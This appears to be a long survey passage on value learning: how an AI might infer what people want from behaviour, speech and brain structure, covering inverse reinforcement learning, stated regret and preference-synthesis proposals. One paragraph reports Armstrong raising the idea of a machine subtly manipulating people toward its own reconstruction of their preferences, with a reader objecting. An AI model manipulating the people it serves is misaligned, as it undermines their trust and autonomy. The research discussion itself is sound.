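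The 99.9% figure measures only whether people considered each behaviour good, not whether all seven appeared in every society's records or how people chose between them. Someone who approves of both helping family and dividing things fairly still has to decide whether to give a nephew the job. In 2024, Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry used a computer to count morally relevant words in accounts of another 196 societies. They again found most of the seven in most societies, though a word count is a cruder measure than reading the passages.

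In the Moral Machine experiment, published in 2018, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked visitors to a website whom a self-driving car should spare when it could not avoid killing somebody. They collected almost 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Overall, people most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old.

The strength of these preferences varied. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three broad clusters, labelled Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. The preference for sparing humans over pets was also weaker in the Southern cluster than elsewhere. The participants were volunteers, mostly educated men in their twenties and thirties, so the real variation between people may be greater than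 the website recorded. A later study, also led by Awad, covered 70,000 people in 42 countries. Participants across these countries ranked three versions of a classic dilemma in the same order, but differed in how willing they were to sacrifice one person for several.

Nearly all people agree when researchers ask whether a kind of behaviour is good, but they agree less about how much of one good thing they would give up for another. A machine that has to act needs information about these trade-offs more often than information about which behaviour is good. Whether widespread agreement would entitle engineers to build a value into a machine is a separate question.

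### Same values, opposite wishes

An example with invented numbers shows how much the weights matter. Ana and Ben each have elderly parents who need help, and each is offered a demanding job in a distant city. Both value only achievement and benevolence, and they agree on the facts. Moving scores 8 for achievement and 2 for benevolence, while staying scores 3 and 6.

| Person | Weight on achievement | Weight on benevolence | Worth of moving | Worth of staying | Wants to |
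|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.7 | 0.3 | 6.2 | 3.9 | Move |
| Ben | 0.3 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 5.1 | Stay |

If the two weights add up to 1, anyone whose weight on achievement exceeds 4/9, or about 0.44, wants to move. An observer who knows that a person holds both values, but considers every weight between 0 and 1 equally likely, would put the chance that she wants to move at 56%, so knowing which values she holds barely helps him predict her decision.

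A ranking helps much more. If the observer also assumes that benevolence comes first, as it did in the average rankings, the weight on achievement must be below 0.5. The chance that the person wants to stay then rises to 89%. This prediction is right for Ben but wrong for Ana, and the observer would be quite confident about both. Ana's behaviour could correct the mistake, but only if the observer trusts her planning. If guilt makes her stay, he will take her decision as confirmation that she wants to.

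Sarma and Hay are more hopeful about such disagreements. They describe two friends choosing a restaurant, one of whom wants Indian food and the other Italian. If the first really wants something spicy and the second wants noodles, a Thai restaurant will satisfy both. Sarma and Hay suggest that many conflicts between cultures may be like this, and that a capable enough machine might find solutions people have missed. A good job near Ana's and Ben's parents would be such a solution. If there isn't one, the choice depends on the weights, and knowing that Ana and Ben share the same underlying values doesn't help.

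Weights may also change within one person. Davis and Montag (2019), in *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience*, report that research strongly links imbalances among the seven systems to disorders such as depression. If so, an observer who watched someone during a depressive episode could estimate that person's weights correctly and still be wrong about what the person would want after recovering. The list of systems gives no reason to prefer either set of weights.

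### Inferring values from other values

An observer could assume that everyone's values fit together in the same way, rather than assuming which values people share. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, starts from the fact that people care about many things they never get to show in their behaviour. For example, he does not want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to run away from one. He is also confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, feels the same, because he infers it from other things the cousin presumably values, such as health.

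According to de Font-Reaulx, people value many outcomes because of what they expect those outcomes to lead to. The value of an outcome $o$ is

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

where $r(o)$ is its value in itself and $x_i$ are the things it affects. The impact on each $x$ is the difference that $o$ makes to its expected value:

$$\text{Impact}(o,x) = \big[V(x)P(x \mid o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x \mid o)\big] - \big[V(x)P(x \mid \neg o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x \mid \neg o)\big]$$

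Here $\neg$ means "not", and the probabilities are the person's beliefs. De Font-Reaulx adds that these probabilities should describe what would happen if somebody brought $o$ about, because otherwise things that merely tend to occur with $o$ would count as its effects. The sum should also include only direct effects, or it will count some consequences twice.

His example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. Suppose she values flu at −100 and avoiding it at 0, and thinks the vaccine reduces her risk from 20% to 5%. If she gets nothing else from it, the vaccine is worth $-5 - (-20) = 15$ to her. If she believes she is already immune, it is worth nothing to her. An observer can also infer from her clinic appointment that she dislikes flu, and from that how she would feel about a colleague who comes to work with a fever.

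De Font-Reaulx argues that standard IRL might instead conclude that Miriam enjoys being vaccinated, and so miss her reason. This criticism is fair if the observer's model leaves out the flu. If the model includes it, the observer can already value earlier actions by their later outcomes, as the equation for $Q$ does. He may still be unable to tell whether she likes the vaccine or its result, just as he could not tell whether the neighbour likes getting up or being up. Assuming that people rarely value medical procedures for their own sake would resolve this ambiguity, but that assumption is about the content of values, not their structure.

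No experiment has yet tested the method. De Font-Reaulx cites neuroscience research that explains much of human motivation as calculations of expected value, and points out that people easily predict each other's attitude to scorpions. Both support the idea that people value some things as means to other things, but neither shows that people's values are consistent enough for a machine to calculate most of them from a few.

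The method also relies on knowing what the person believes. De Font-Reaulx describes someone who values smoking because he falsely thinks it has little effect on his health. A machine could calculate how much he values smoking now, or how much he would value it if he knew the risks. De Font-Reaulx leaves open which of these values the machine should serve.

The scorpion is an easy case because everything the cousin is likely to care about counts against it. When all of a person's basic values favor the same choice, any positive weights give the same answer, so the observer doesn't need to know them. De Font-Reaulx makes a similar argument about unprecedented catastrophes, which would damage nearly everything people care about. Stopping a machine from inferring that somebody wants a disaster is probably the best use for an assumption of shared values, but the machine can't use that assumption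 to work out whether Ana wants to move.

Conflict within one person is harder still, and de Font-Reaulx does not discuss it. Suppose the snoozer, who wants to be up but gives in, could raise her chance of getting up at six from 10% to 80% by putting the alarm across the room. Her rewards are 5 for an early start and 3 for staying in bed, so the new position is worth $4.6 - 3.2 = 1.4$ to her. At six in the morning, she values the early start at only 1, so the new position is worth $1.4 - 2.8 = -1.4$.

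The formula works for both calculations, but someone has to decide which of the snoozer's valuations to put into it. De Font-Reaulx defines a person's valuation of an outcome as how she would judge it if she encountered it. The snoozer would encounter the distant alarm at six, half asleep, and would probably judge it a terrible idea, though by noon she might be glad of it.

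## Proposals that use self-report and mental structure

An observer could learn what the snoozer thinks of an alarm across the room by asking her at noon, or by examining how she decides at six. These methods rely on the last two of the seven candidate assumptions, that people's sincere reports are evidence and that the structure of their thinking is too.

The proofs about behaviour, including Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, still apply when a person's answers are added to the record, because answering a question is also an action. A woman who says she wanted to be up may just enjoy saying so. The observer therefore has to assume that what people say is related to what they want.

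### Stated regret

One of Armstrong's early proposals was to assume that people are right when they say they regret something. In *Normative assumptions: regret*, he tries this on a person who has a 50% chance of receiving a sword and a 50% chance of receiving an iPhone. She says that she is happy with the gift whenever she gets the sword, and that she is unhappy with it whenever she gets the iPhone. Armstrong writes her reward as

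$$R = \alpha R(s-i) + \beta R(h-\neg h) + \gamma R(h-\neg h \mid s) + \delta R(h-\neg h \mid i)$$

Here $s$ is the sword, $i$ the iPhone, $h$ the statement that she is happy and $\neg h$ the statement that she is unhappy. The number $\alpha$ is how much more she values the sword than the iPhone, and $\beta$ is how much she likes saying that she is happy, whatever she receives. The numbers $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are the amounts added to $\beta$ when she receives the sword and the iPhone, respectively. Any of the four numbers can be negative.

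Armstrong allows two planners, a fully rational one that always picks the better statement and a fully anti-rational one that always picks the worse. After a sword, saying that she is happy is worth $\beta+\gamma$ more to her than saying the opposite, and after an iPhone it is worth $\beta+\delta$ more. If she is rational, the first sum can't be negative and the second can't be positive. If she is anti-rational, the signs reverse. Her behaviour therefore leaves

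$$\text{rational: } \gamma \ge -\beta \ge \delta \qquad\qquad \text{anti-rational: } \gamma \le -\beta \le \delta$$

Neither condition contains $\alpha$, because chance picked the gift and nothing she did shows whether she likes swords. Assuming that stated regret is accurate adds $\alpha \ge 0$ to both conditions, which rules out anyone who would rather have had the iPhone. But both planners remain possible, as an example with two people and invented numbers shows.

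| Planner | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | $\delta$ | What she would like to say | What she says |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | The truth | The truth |
| Anti-rational | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | A lie | The truth |

The anti-rational person wants the sword and wants to lie about it, but she is so bad at lying that she always tells the truth. A machine would correctly give both of them a sword, then help the anti-rational one complain about it.

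Armstrong then lets the person influence her chances of getting the sword. If she tries to get it and then says she is happy with it, she can't be anti-rational about everything, because an anti-rational person who wanted the sword would have tried to avoid it. She might still be rational about gifts and anti-rational about speech. That planner is more complicated than one that is rational throughout, so a preference for simplicity now counts against it, especially if she behaves consistently in many versions of the experiment.

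This fails because stated regret is not always accurate. She may be talking to a beloved but formal relative who has just given her the present, or about a different gift. Once the observer needs complicated rules for when to believe her, simplicity no longer favours the hypothesis that she plans sensibly. A commenter on the post imagined a disorder in which someone regrets every choice, so that the regret carries no information about what she wants. Armstrong also warns that a machine relying on this assumption alone might just minimise regret. He suggests asking people when expressions of regret are likely to be genuine, or looking for signs of genuine regret in the brain and body.

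If the snoozer says at noon that she regrets staying in bed, the assumption rules out the reading that she simply wants the sleep. To choose between the two remaining readings, the observer also has to believe her explanation. "I knew it was a mistake when I did it" fits a woman who gives in, while "I thought I had ten more minutes" fits one who misjudges the time.

Armstrong thinks such assumptions are part of the definition of what a person wants, and so can't be correct or incorrect. The only test, in his view, is whether people judge the definition to be a good one. A commenter objected that this presupposes moral anti-realism, the view that there are no moral facts for a definition to match. Whoever is right, researchers could test part of the assumption by checking whether people who regret their late mornings choose the distant alarm when offered it the night before.

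### Answers, emotions and narratives

People make many statements about their values besides expressions of regret. In *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives* (2017), Armstrong argues that an observer shouldn't use them all, because people lie, mislead and contradict themselves. Engineers could train a system on a database of labelled lies, but people would have to supply the labels, and someone who falsely denies being racist can also falsely label the denial honest. If other people do the labelling, the system learns to judge statements by the labellers' biases.

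Honest answers are unreliable too, since they can depend on the order of the questions. The snoozer could honestly say that she wants to be up if the interviewer has just asked about her career, and that she wants the rest if he has just asked about her health. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have blind spots about their own biases.

Armstrong then looks at how people recognise a bias. Nobody thinks it irrational to want cereal in the morning and curry at lunch, because time and appetite affect what people want to eat. But people call it irrational to change a choice for an irrelevant reason. Logic can show that two choices conflict if the situations are the same, but someone has to decide which differences between situations matter.

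Armstrong illustrates this with three versions of the anchoring experiment. In the usual version, buyers hear a random number before they make an offer. In another, the seller insults or compliments them, and Armstrong bets that those who hear a compliment would pay more. In a third, the experimenters broadcast the whole exchange to the world. In all three, something other than the product affects the price. Armstrong would call the response to the random number a bias and the response in the broadcast version perfectly rational, and he would place the response to the private insult somewhere in between.

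He explains these judgements by narratives, the stories people tell about themselves and each other, which feature pride and shame prominently but leave out recently heard numbers. A commenter made a similar point about money pumps, in which a trader exploits someone's circular preferences to take money from her repeatedly. She might enjoy the trades, although economists treat her losses as proof of irrationality. We can call the losses a mistake only if we already believe that people don't care about that kind of enjoyment.

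Armstrong therefore proposes that people first choose the emotions and narratives they consider important and train a system to recognise them. The system would then interpret people's answers in those terms, ask questions and get feedback on its conclusions. He grants that the training in recognising emotions also consists of human answers, but he expects a system that starts with these categories to go wrong less often than one that invents its own, though he offers no test of this. He also accepts that narratives are inconsistent. The snoozer, for example, fits at least two familiar stories, the disciplined woman who slips and the overworked woman who needs her rest. He accepts too that different cultures would resolve such conflicts very differently.

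### A few examples as a key

If people have to supply the categories, it matters how many examples a system needs. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes an optimistic and a pessimistic possibility. In the optimistic one, a few labelled examples are enough, such as "this case of anchoring is a bias" or "people are at least weakly rational". They give the system a rough idea of what a preference is, so it can learn the rest from psychology papers, encyclopedias and novels. Without the examples, the system would treat these texts only as more behaviour to predict. It could predict that a psychologist would write a certain sentence, as it could predict a dishonest politician's speech, without taking either as information about what people want.

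The pessimistic possibility is that preferences and biases are too entangled for a few labelled examples to separate. Armstrong considers anchoring formally very close to a taste preference and quite unlike racial bias or hindsight bias. Moral feelings about purity reuse part of disgust, so the brain may use the same mechanisms for things we categorize differently. If so, a system would sort the labelled cases correctly but make large errors elsewhere, and each correction would bring only a small improvement. A more intelligent system would do no better, just as a more intelligent image classifier could not recover the right categories from wrong labels.

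Armstrong points out that copying the way people interpret each other may not be enough, because this ability may be just as entangled with the rest of the brain, and one would then need to understand it already to find it. Nobody knows how entangled it is. The disagreements among observers in the temptation experiments suggest that the labels would be least reliable for behaviour like the snoozer's.

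In a comment on the same post, Sammy Martin suggests a way to use fewer labels. People's approval and behavior both reflect their preferences, but often with different biases. For example, people discount the future more steeply when they act than when they say what they want. A system that compared the two could attribute the differences to bias. The snoozer approves of early starts but stays in bed, so the system would infer that either her approval or her behavior is biased. It could not tell which without assuming that approval is more trustworthy, and she might approve of early starts because she wants to sound hard-working. Any bias that affected approval and behavior equally would also look like a preference. Martin accepts that some labels would still be necessary and says that how many fewer the system would need is an empirical question.

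Robot researchers already combine behaviour with speech, for a narrower purpose. According to *Masked IRL* (2025), neither demonstrations nor language is sufficient alone. A system that learns from a demonstration may rely on accidental features of the demonstration. An instruction such as "Stay away from my laptop" indicates which features matter, and the demonstration can help to clarify a vague instruction. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses targeted explanations to correct rewards that a robot has got wrong. A robot can usually trust such instructions, since somebody who wants her laptop left alone has little reason to lie about it and is unlikely to regret the request soon afterwards.

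Researchers can also try to change people's answers to fit the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could be influenced to express their preferences in closer agreement with the model that an algorithm assumes. To the extent that this succeeds, the assumption holds for the participants because of the intervention, and it need not hold for people who have not had the same treatment.

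### Two reasons for one call

An observer who distrusts what people say could look at how they think. Armstrong and Mindermann's Appendix C describes a hand of Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which players combine two cards of their own with five shared ones. The shared cards are the seven of hearts, the ten of clubs, the ten of spades, the queen of clubs and the king of diamonds. Alice holds two more kings, so she has a full house of kings and tens. Bob can beat her only with the other two tens, one of the 990 hands he could have, but he has been playing very confidently.

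Alice calls, meaning she matches Bob's bet and the better hand takes the money. She may want the money and trust the odds. Or she may want Bob. In that case, his confidence has convinced her that he holds the tens, and she hopes to flatter him by letting him win big. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand. The table compares the programs that Armstrong and Mindermann write for her, with an invented figure of 30% for her reading of Bob.

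| Step | Alice wants money | Alice wants Bob |
|---|---|---|
| She estimates her chance of winning from | Her own cards and the shared ones | Bob's behaviour |
| Her estimate | 99.9% | 30% |
| She calls if the estimate is | Above 50% | Below 50% |
| Her move | Call | Call |

Anyone who could read the program would know what Alice wants, even though her move fits both motives. The theorem about behaviour does not rule this out, because the program contains information that the policy does not.

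But the programs are easy to read only because their variables have names. Without the names, the Alice who wants Bob calculates some number from his behaviour and calls if it is below one half. If that number is her chance of winning, she is trying to lose, but if it is the chance that Bob's confidence is genuine, she thinks he is bluffing and is playing for money. Philosophers call the question of what makes an internal symbol stand for one thing in the world and not another the problem of symbol grounding. The problem is harder for a human Alice because neurons have no names.

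Armstrong later suggested working out empirically what an internal variable represents by checking what it predicts. A variable that tends to be high in hands that Alice goes on to win is probably her estimate of her chance of winning, while one that tends to be high when Bob turns out to have a strong hand is probably her estimate of his strength. He warns that searching through enough complicated combinations of variables will turn up one that matches almost anything.

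The method also assumes that people's beliefs are right more often than wrong. If Alice misreads Bob so that her estimate of her chance of winning is highest when she is about to lose, an observer would mistake it for an estimate of her chance of losing and get her motive backwards. The assumption that people do better than chance plays the same role in inferring what they want.

### Three kinds of access to a mind

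In 2020, Armstrong distinguished three levels of knowledge about an agent.

| Access | What the observer knows about the snoozer | What the observer still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | What she would do in every situation | The steps that lead to it |
| White-box | The steps, for instance that a signal from the clock affects her choice | What the steps mean |
| Structured white-box | Which steps are beliefs, which are preferences and which select the action | Nothing, if the labels are right |

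Complete access at one level gives complete knowledge of that level, so the difficulty is in moving to the next. Many internal mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, but Armstrong thinks a preference for simplicity works well for choosing among them. He thinks it fails at the next level, where the observer has to label the mechanism's parts.

In Armstrong's basic diagram, beliefs and preferences both receive observations and feed into a third part, which selects the action. Swapping the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" leaves the diagram unchanged. An observer could also draw the boundaries so that the part that selects the action includes nearly everything, while beliefs and preferences only pass information along. This is the indifferent decomposition again, which he argues is simpler than the sensible labelling because it doesn't require specifying where the real boundaries lie.

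A critic replied that boundaries add little to a program's length, and that dividing a program into reusable parts often makes it shorter. In hockey, for example, the teams switch ends for the second period, and a description that separates each team's goal from its methods needs only one change when they do. Armstrong answered that the division that shortens a program most need not be the one that isolates preferences, and agreed that the question deserves empirical study. The critic has a good case for hockey, where the goal is fixed and explicit, but nobody has shown that the snoozer's brain divides so conveniently.

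Further assumptions can narrow the possible labels. Armstrong suggests assuming that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, which would prevent the swap. This works for a lasting wish to start early, but it might class a wish for ten more minutes of sleep as a belief, because that wish can vanish as soon as she gets up. Other assumptions include that "red faces and shouting" are signs of anger and that sudden changes in preferences are signs of a personal crisis. These assumptions are all plausible, but somebody has to add them.

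People already seem to have some structured access to one another's minds. When a speaker freezes on stage, most of the audience knows she is afraid. Armstrong attributes this to theory of mind, a shared ability to interpret others that a machine may lack.

Brain recordings give researchers partial white-box access. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses behaviour to infer both the average reward and how the reward varies, and one of its tests uses 159 sequences of spontaneous behaviour in mice. The researchers checked the inferred rewards against recordings of dopamine, a chemical that carries reward-related signals in the brain. The method did not take these recordings as input. The average inferred reward correlated with the dopamine level at around 0.3, so a straight-line relation between them would account for about 9% of the variation. The two also varied in a reasonably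 similar way. This check assumes that dopamine tracks what a mouse wants, and that assumption is itself a label on an internal variable.

### Building a utility function from partial preferences

In 2019, Armstrong combined many of these ideas into a research agenda for turning one person's preferences into a single utility function, which plays the same role as a reward function here. The Future of Life Institute's podcast page *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes the agenda as a kind of IRL in which the machine does most of the inference but people must build in the right assumptions.

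Armstrong's construction starts from partial preferences. In a person's own mental model of a situation, these compare two outcomes that differ in only one respect, as in "I wish I was rich". Armstrong says explicitly that treating these comparisons as preferences is a choice.

1. Collect the partial preferences that the person has, or would form in answer to short hypothetical questions, together with how strongly she holds them. The questions have to be short because a long story could create the preference it was meant to reveal.
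2. Group similar preferences and extend each one to situations that she has not considered, giving less weight to those about extreme or unfamiliar situations.
3. Put them on a common scale and add them up, according to their weights.
4. Raise or lower the weights according to her meta-preferences, which are preferences about her own preferences, such as a wish to be more generous.
5. Let her views about the method itself, such as a liking for simple moral systems, affect how the earlier steps work.

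The procedure changes preferences that depend on a false belief. If a man wants to date someone only because he wrongly expects it to make him happy and respected, the procedure keeps his wish for happiness and respect but steers him away from the relationship.

Suppose that at six in the morning, the snoozer's preference for staying in bed has a weight of 5 and her preference for getting up early has a weight of 3. If her wish to be someone who keeps to her plans halves the weight of staying in bed, to 2.5, she gets up. If it cuts the weight by a quarter, to 3.75, she stays in bed. The outcome depends on how strongly a meta-preference affects the preferences below it. Armstrong wants that effect to reflect how strongly the person holds each of them, so that a vague ideal does not override a deep attachment.

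Armstrong defines the utility function for a person at a particular time, so it also depends on when the person is asked. The snoozer would give different weights at six than at noon. Armstrong suggests averaging over a period, but notes that a short period gives too much importance to momentary urges, while a long one leaves more time for her values to drift or for somebody to manipulate them.

Armstrong hopes that such choices will matter little, because a range of reasonable methods should all avoid disaster. If a faulty extrapolation began to favour killing everyone, most people's strong preference against that would count heavily against it. This is a good reason to expect the procedure to avoid outcomes that nearly everybody rejects, but not to expect it to choose the right time for an alarm.

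Critics have questioned other steps. One said that he values the existence of positive conscious experiences but has no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system is having one, so he could not see how standard machine learning would extend that preference. Armstrong agreed that it could not yet do so, and treated the difficulty as a symbol grounding problem. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects more broadly to representing values by a utility function, because some values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale exists on which to weigh them. Armstrong wants a utility function mainly because it tends to remain stable when a machine modifies itself. That stability is useful to engineers, but it does not show that a person's values fit on one scale. His worked example, *Full toy model for preference learning*, led him to think there may be a cleaner way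 to combine partial preferences.

People may also reject the result. Armstrong expects that someone told by a machine what she really prefers will almost inevitably answer "no!", whatever it says. He suggests involving people in constructing the result, and raises the possibility of subtly manipulating them towards it if it is clearly safe. A reader replied that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the machine less, and that it would be better to let them change the result and learn from the consequences. Armstrong gave the whole approach at least a 10% chance of leading to safe AI.

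### Values read from the brain

June Ku's proposal specifies a goal for an AI system in computer code. It assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult human brains in it, and it does not use interviews. Ku summarises it in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, an outline from late 2019.

The system first searches for the decision algorithm that a brain implements, a mathematical object with beliefs, preferences and rules for choosing. An algorithm qualifies only if, at each step, translating the brain's state into the algorithm's terms and then applying the algorithm gives the same result as letting the brain run and then translating. From the algorithms that qualify, the system selects one that compresses the brain's workings well, has coherent beliefs, chooses effective means to its ends and explains as much of the brain as possible.

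The matching requirement depends on information that behaviour cannot supply. It could exclude an account on which the snoozer wants to do exactly what she does, if nothing in her brain corresponds to such a want. The preference for effective choices favours that account, since it makes all her choices effective. No one knows whether the requirement or the preference would prevail, because no computer can run the full procedure.

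The system then works out the brain's "rational utility function", which is what the person would value if she made better decisions by her own standards. Ku distinguishes ordinary decisions from higher-order ones, which are about what to value or how to decide. The system simulates every way in which the person might develop. It gives more weight to the versions that best satisfy her higher-order standards, remain recognisably her and are likely to occur. It then combines their values into a compromise. Finally, it does the same across people.

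A reader asked how the system would tell an improvement from a distortion, since what seems like a bias in one person may be a taste in another. Ku answered that a distortion is any change in someone's values caused by something other than satisfying her own higher-order standards, such as noise or mere association. If the snoozer came to love early mornings because she had concluded that they suited her plans, the change would count in full. If she came to love them because the kitchen smelled of coffee, it would be a distortion. The definition is clear, but it gives authority to the part of her that sets standards, and many people would say they acquired some of their best tastes by association.

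Another objection is that whether wants best explain a brain's behavior depends on who needs the explanation. A being that knew the position of every particle could predict the brain from physics alone, without referring to beliefs or wants. Ku replies that wants are real whenever physical states play the right role. That may be so, but someone still has to specify the right role, and Ku's list of criteria is one way to specify it.

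One reader also pointed out that the outline ranked outcomes without measuring how much better one was than another. The ranking therefore could not be used to choose between a middling outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku agreed and planned to rank gambles as well.

### How many assumptions remain

The table counts the decisions someone has to make before each method can start. Another reader might divide them differently, but the large constructions would still need several times as many as the simple ones.

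| Proposal | Decisions | What they are |
|---|---|---|
| Stated regret | 3 | Regret is accurate; when to make exceptions; simpler planners are likelier |
| Answers, emotions and narratives | 3 | Which emotions and narratives matter; how to resolve conflicts between them; whose feedback to use |
| Reading the algorithm | 2 | Wants are variables in it; a variable means what it predicts |
| Armstrong's agenda | 8 | Mental comparisons are preferences; short questions reveal them; which period to use; unfamiliar cases count for less; weights add up; meta-preferences adjust them; false beliefs don't count; how to check for disaster |
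| Ku's proposal | 8 | Brains implement decision algorithms; compression, coherence, effectiveness and scope select the right one; higher-order standards have authority; other influences distort; how to combine possible selves and different people |

Each list, even at eight items, is much shorter than a full description of a person's wants and errors would be. Armstrong says that his method rests on a small number of arbitrary choices, and Ku wrote an entire early version as a program.

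The short entries also contain more assumptions than they appear to. "When to make exceptions" could cover every social occasion on which people say things they don't mean, and "a variable means what it predicts" leaves most of the work until somebody can measure the variables. The two constructions have long lists partly because they specify what the simple proposals leave open.

Both constructions are logically strong, since each is meant to fix a complete ranking of outcomes for every person. Most purposes require less. For example, a machine that sets an alarm does not need information about its user's views on consciousness. Her sincere reports of regret at noon about having snoozed might be sufficient, if she makes them often enough.

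Both constructions assume that a person's judgements about her own preferences can overrule those preferences. This works for a woman who wants to be up but gives in to sleep, if she holds that judgement strongly enough, but not for a woman who has never formed a view about what kind of sleeper she wants to be.

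## What working applications assume, and whether it carries over

Engineers have built many systems that learn from people's behaviour, and each depends on some assumption about how people choose. Nobody has yet built a machine that reads a person's wants from her brain or adds up all her mental comparisons. The table compares four uses.

| Use | Data | Assumed planner | Assumed form of reward | Known failure |
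|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route and activity choice | GPS traces, travel diaries, ticket records | Noisy choice of the next road or activity, looking ahead to a destination or the end of the day | A sum of costs and benefits along the way, such as minutes, tolls and comfort | A school run, a map error or a gap in the GPS record can look like a taste |
| Robots taught by people | Demonstrations, comparisons, pushes, use of the off switch | Noisy choice among the options the person is thought to have had | Often a weighted sum of features of the robot's path | A robot that overrates its teacher's skill takes her slips for wishes |
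| Online recommendation | Clicks, likes, time spent | People consume what they value | A value for each item | Impulsive viewing counts as liking |
| Language models trained on ratings | Choices between two answers | Noisy choice, usually with one $\beta$ for all raters and questions | A score for each answer | A bias that raters share ends up in the score |

Engineers in three of the four fields use the exponential formula of Boltzmann rationality or a close variant. Recommendation systems need not use the formula, but Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that the user models behind them treat what people do as a guide to what they want. These models share Boltzmann rationality's core assumption that people more often choose what is worth more to them.

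### One formula for many kinds of behaviour

Someone teaching a robot may show it a path, pick the better of two paths, push its arm or switch it off. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* treats all of these as the same kind of noisy choice. The researcher has to supply the set of options the person chose from, and a rule $\psi$ that translates each option into something the robot could do. The probability that she chooses option $c$ is then

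$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c'} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c'))\big)}$$

where $r$ is the reward of a robot's path and the sum runs over all her options.

Demonstrations and comparisons need no translation because the options are already paths. A demonstrator chooses from every path she could have shown, and a person making a comparison chooses between two. A person who pushes the robot chooses from all the pushes she could have given. Each push translates into the robot's planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the position the push moves the robot to.

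Under this scheme, a robot can learn what its owner wants from being switched off. Suppose a robot is about to roll across a rug and its owner switches it off. She could either switch it off, so that it stayed where it was, or do nothing, so that it carried on. Staying put is worth 0 to her, and crossing the rug is worth either 2 or −2. With $\beta$ at 1, she would switch the robot off 12% of the time if crossing is worth 2, and 88% of the time if it is worth −2. A robot that began with even odds should now be 88% sure that she wants it to keep off the rug.

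Other translations depend on psychology. Experiments suggest that people reward or punish a robot for doing better or worse than they expected, so the scheme translates a punishment into the path the person had expected. For verbal instructions, the translation also depends on what else the person could have said. For example, a robot that never moves obeys "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stay still would probably have told it to.

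To combine several signals, the observer multiplies their probabilities, and each signal can have its own $\beta$. This assumes that the signals are independent once the reward is known. If the owner wrongly believes that the rug is fragile, her demonstration and her push will both reflect that belief, and the robot will count one misunderstanding as two pieces of evidence.

The formula looks general partly because it leaves much to the researcher. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies the scheme to six kinds of feedback, one of which is a score on a fixed scale. It maps every score for a path to that same path. On its own, this mapping would make the lowest and highest scores equally likely whatever the person wanted, so researchers need another rule linking high scores to high rewards. Two laboratories could therefore use the same formula and disagree about what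 a person's behaviour means. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* does not claim that every kind of feedback will fit, and it warns that a robot with a wrong model of people may infer a worse reward than a designer could write by hand.

### Fitting beta to each kind of feedback

Even if everyone used the same options and translations, they might need different values of $\beta$. These values are hard to compare because $\beta$ is measured per unit of reward. A value fitted to drivers' choices, where the unit might be a minute, has no meaning for chatbot ratings, where the scale of the scores is arbitrary. Researchers can infer only the product of $\beta$ and the reward from behaviour alone, so they have to know the rewards to compare values of $\beta$.

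In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) meet this requirement by giving a person a known reward function, collecting her feedback and finding the rationality level $\beta$ that fits it best. They then use that $\beta$ to infer rewards they treat as unknown. Earlier researchers had mostly left $\beta$ out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or had used one value for every kind of feedback.

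In simulated gridworlds, they fitted $\beta$ using four known reward functions and five pieces of feedback on each. When the simulated people were very noisy, the fitted value led to much lower regret than a default of 1, and to about the same regret as the true value. Guessing $\beta$ too high did more damage than guessing it too low. To see why, suppose a person once picks an option worth one unit less than the only alternative. Under her true reward, this choice has a probability of 27% if $\beta$ is 1, but only about 1 in 22,000 if $\beta$ is 10. An observer who assumes 10 will almost rule out the true reward because of a single slip. If the person makes no slips, the true reward remains among the best-fitting ones at any $\beta$, so a low guess mainly makes the observer less confident.

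A low guess is less harmless when the robot chooses which questions to ask. In one simulation, Ghosal and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stopping the robot. A robot that assumed 1 throughout underrated comparisons and chose worse questions. (They chose these values to test the method, so the numbers are not measurements of people.)

They also found that no kind of feedback is always the most informative, even when $\beta$ is the same for all of them. Comparisons were more informative when people were noisy, and demonstrations when they were reliable. A careless demonstrator can do almost anything, and much of what she does reveals little about what she wants, whereas a well-chosen comparison limits her to two options that both matter. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* had found in its own tests that demonstrations were best at first and comparisons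 were best for later refinement, but that order is evidently not a general rule.

The evidence from real people is slight. Ghosal and colleagues had seven participants give five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five goals in a gridworld, then fitted $\beta$ to the feedback on four goals and used it to infer the fifth. Fitting $\beta$ helped with demonstrations but made no difference to comparisons, which participants answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the system could choose between the two types of feedback. The study shows that $\beta$ can depend on the interface and that a fitted value can carry over to a new goal in the same game. But the researchers deliberately made the demonstration controls slippery, so the study can't show that demonstrations are generally noisier than comparisons, and it didn't test whether either fitted value would hold outside the game.

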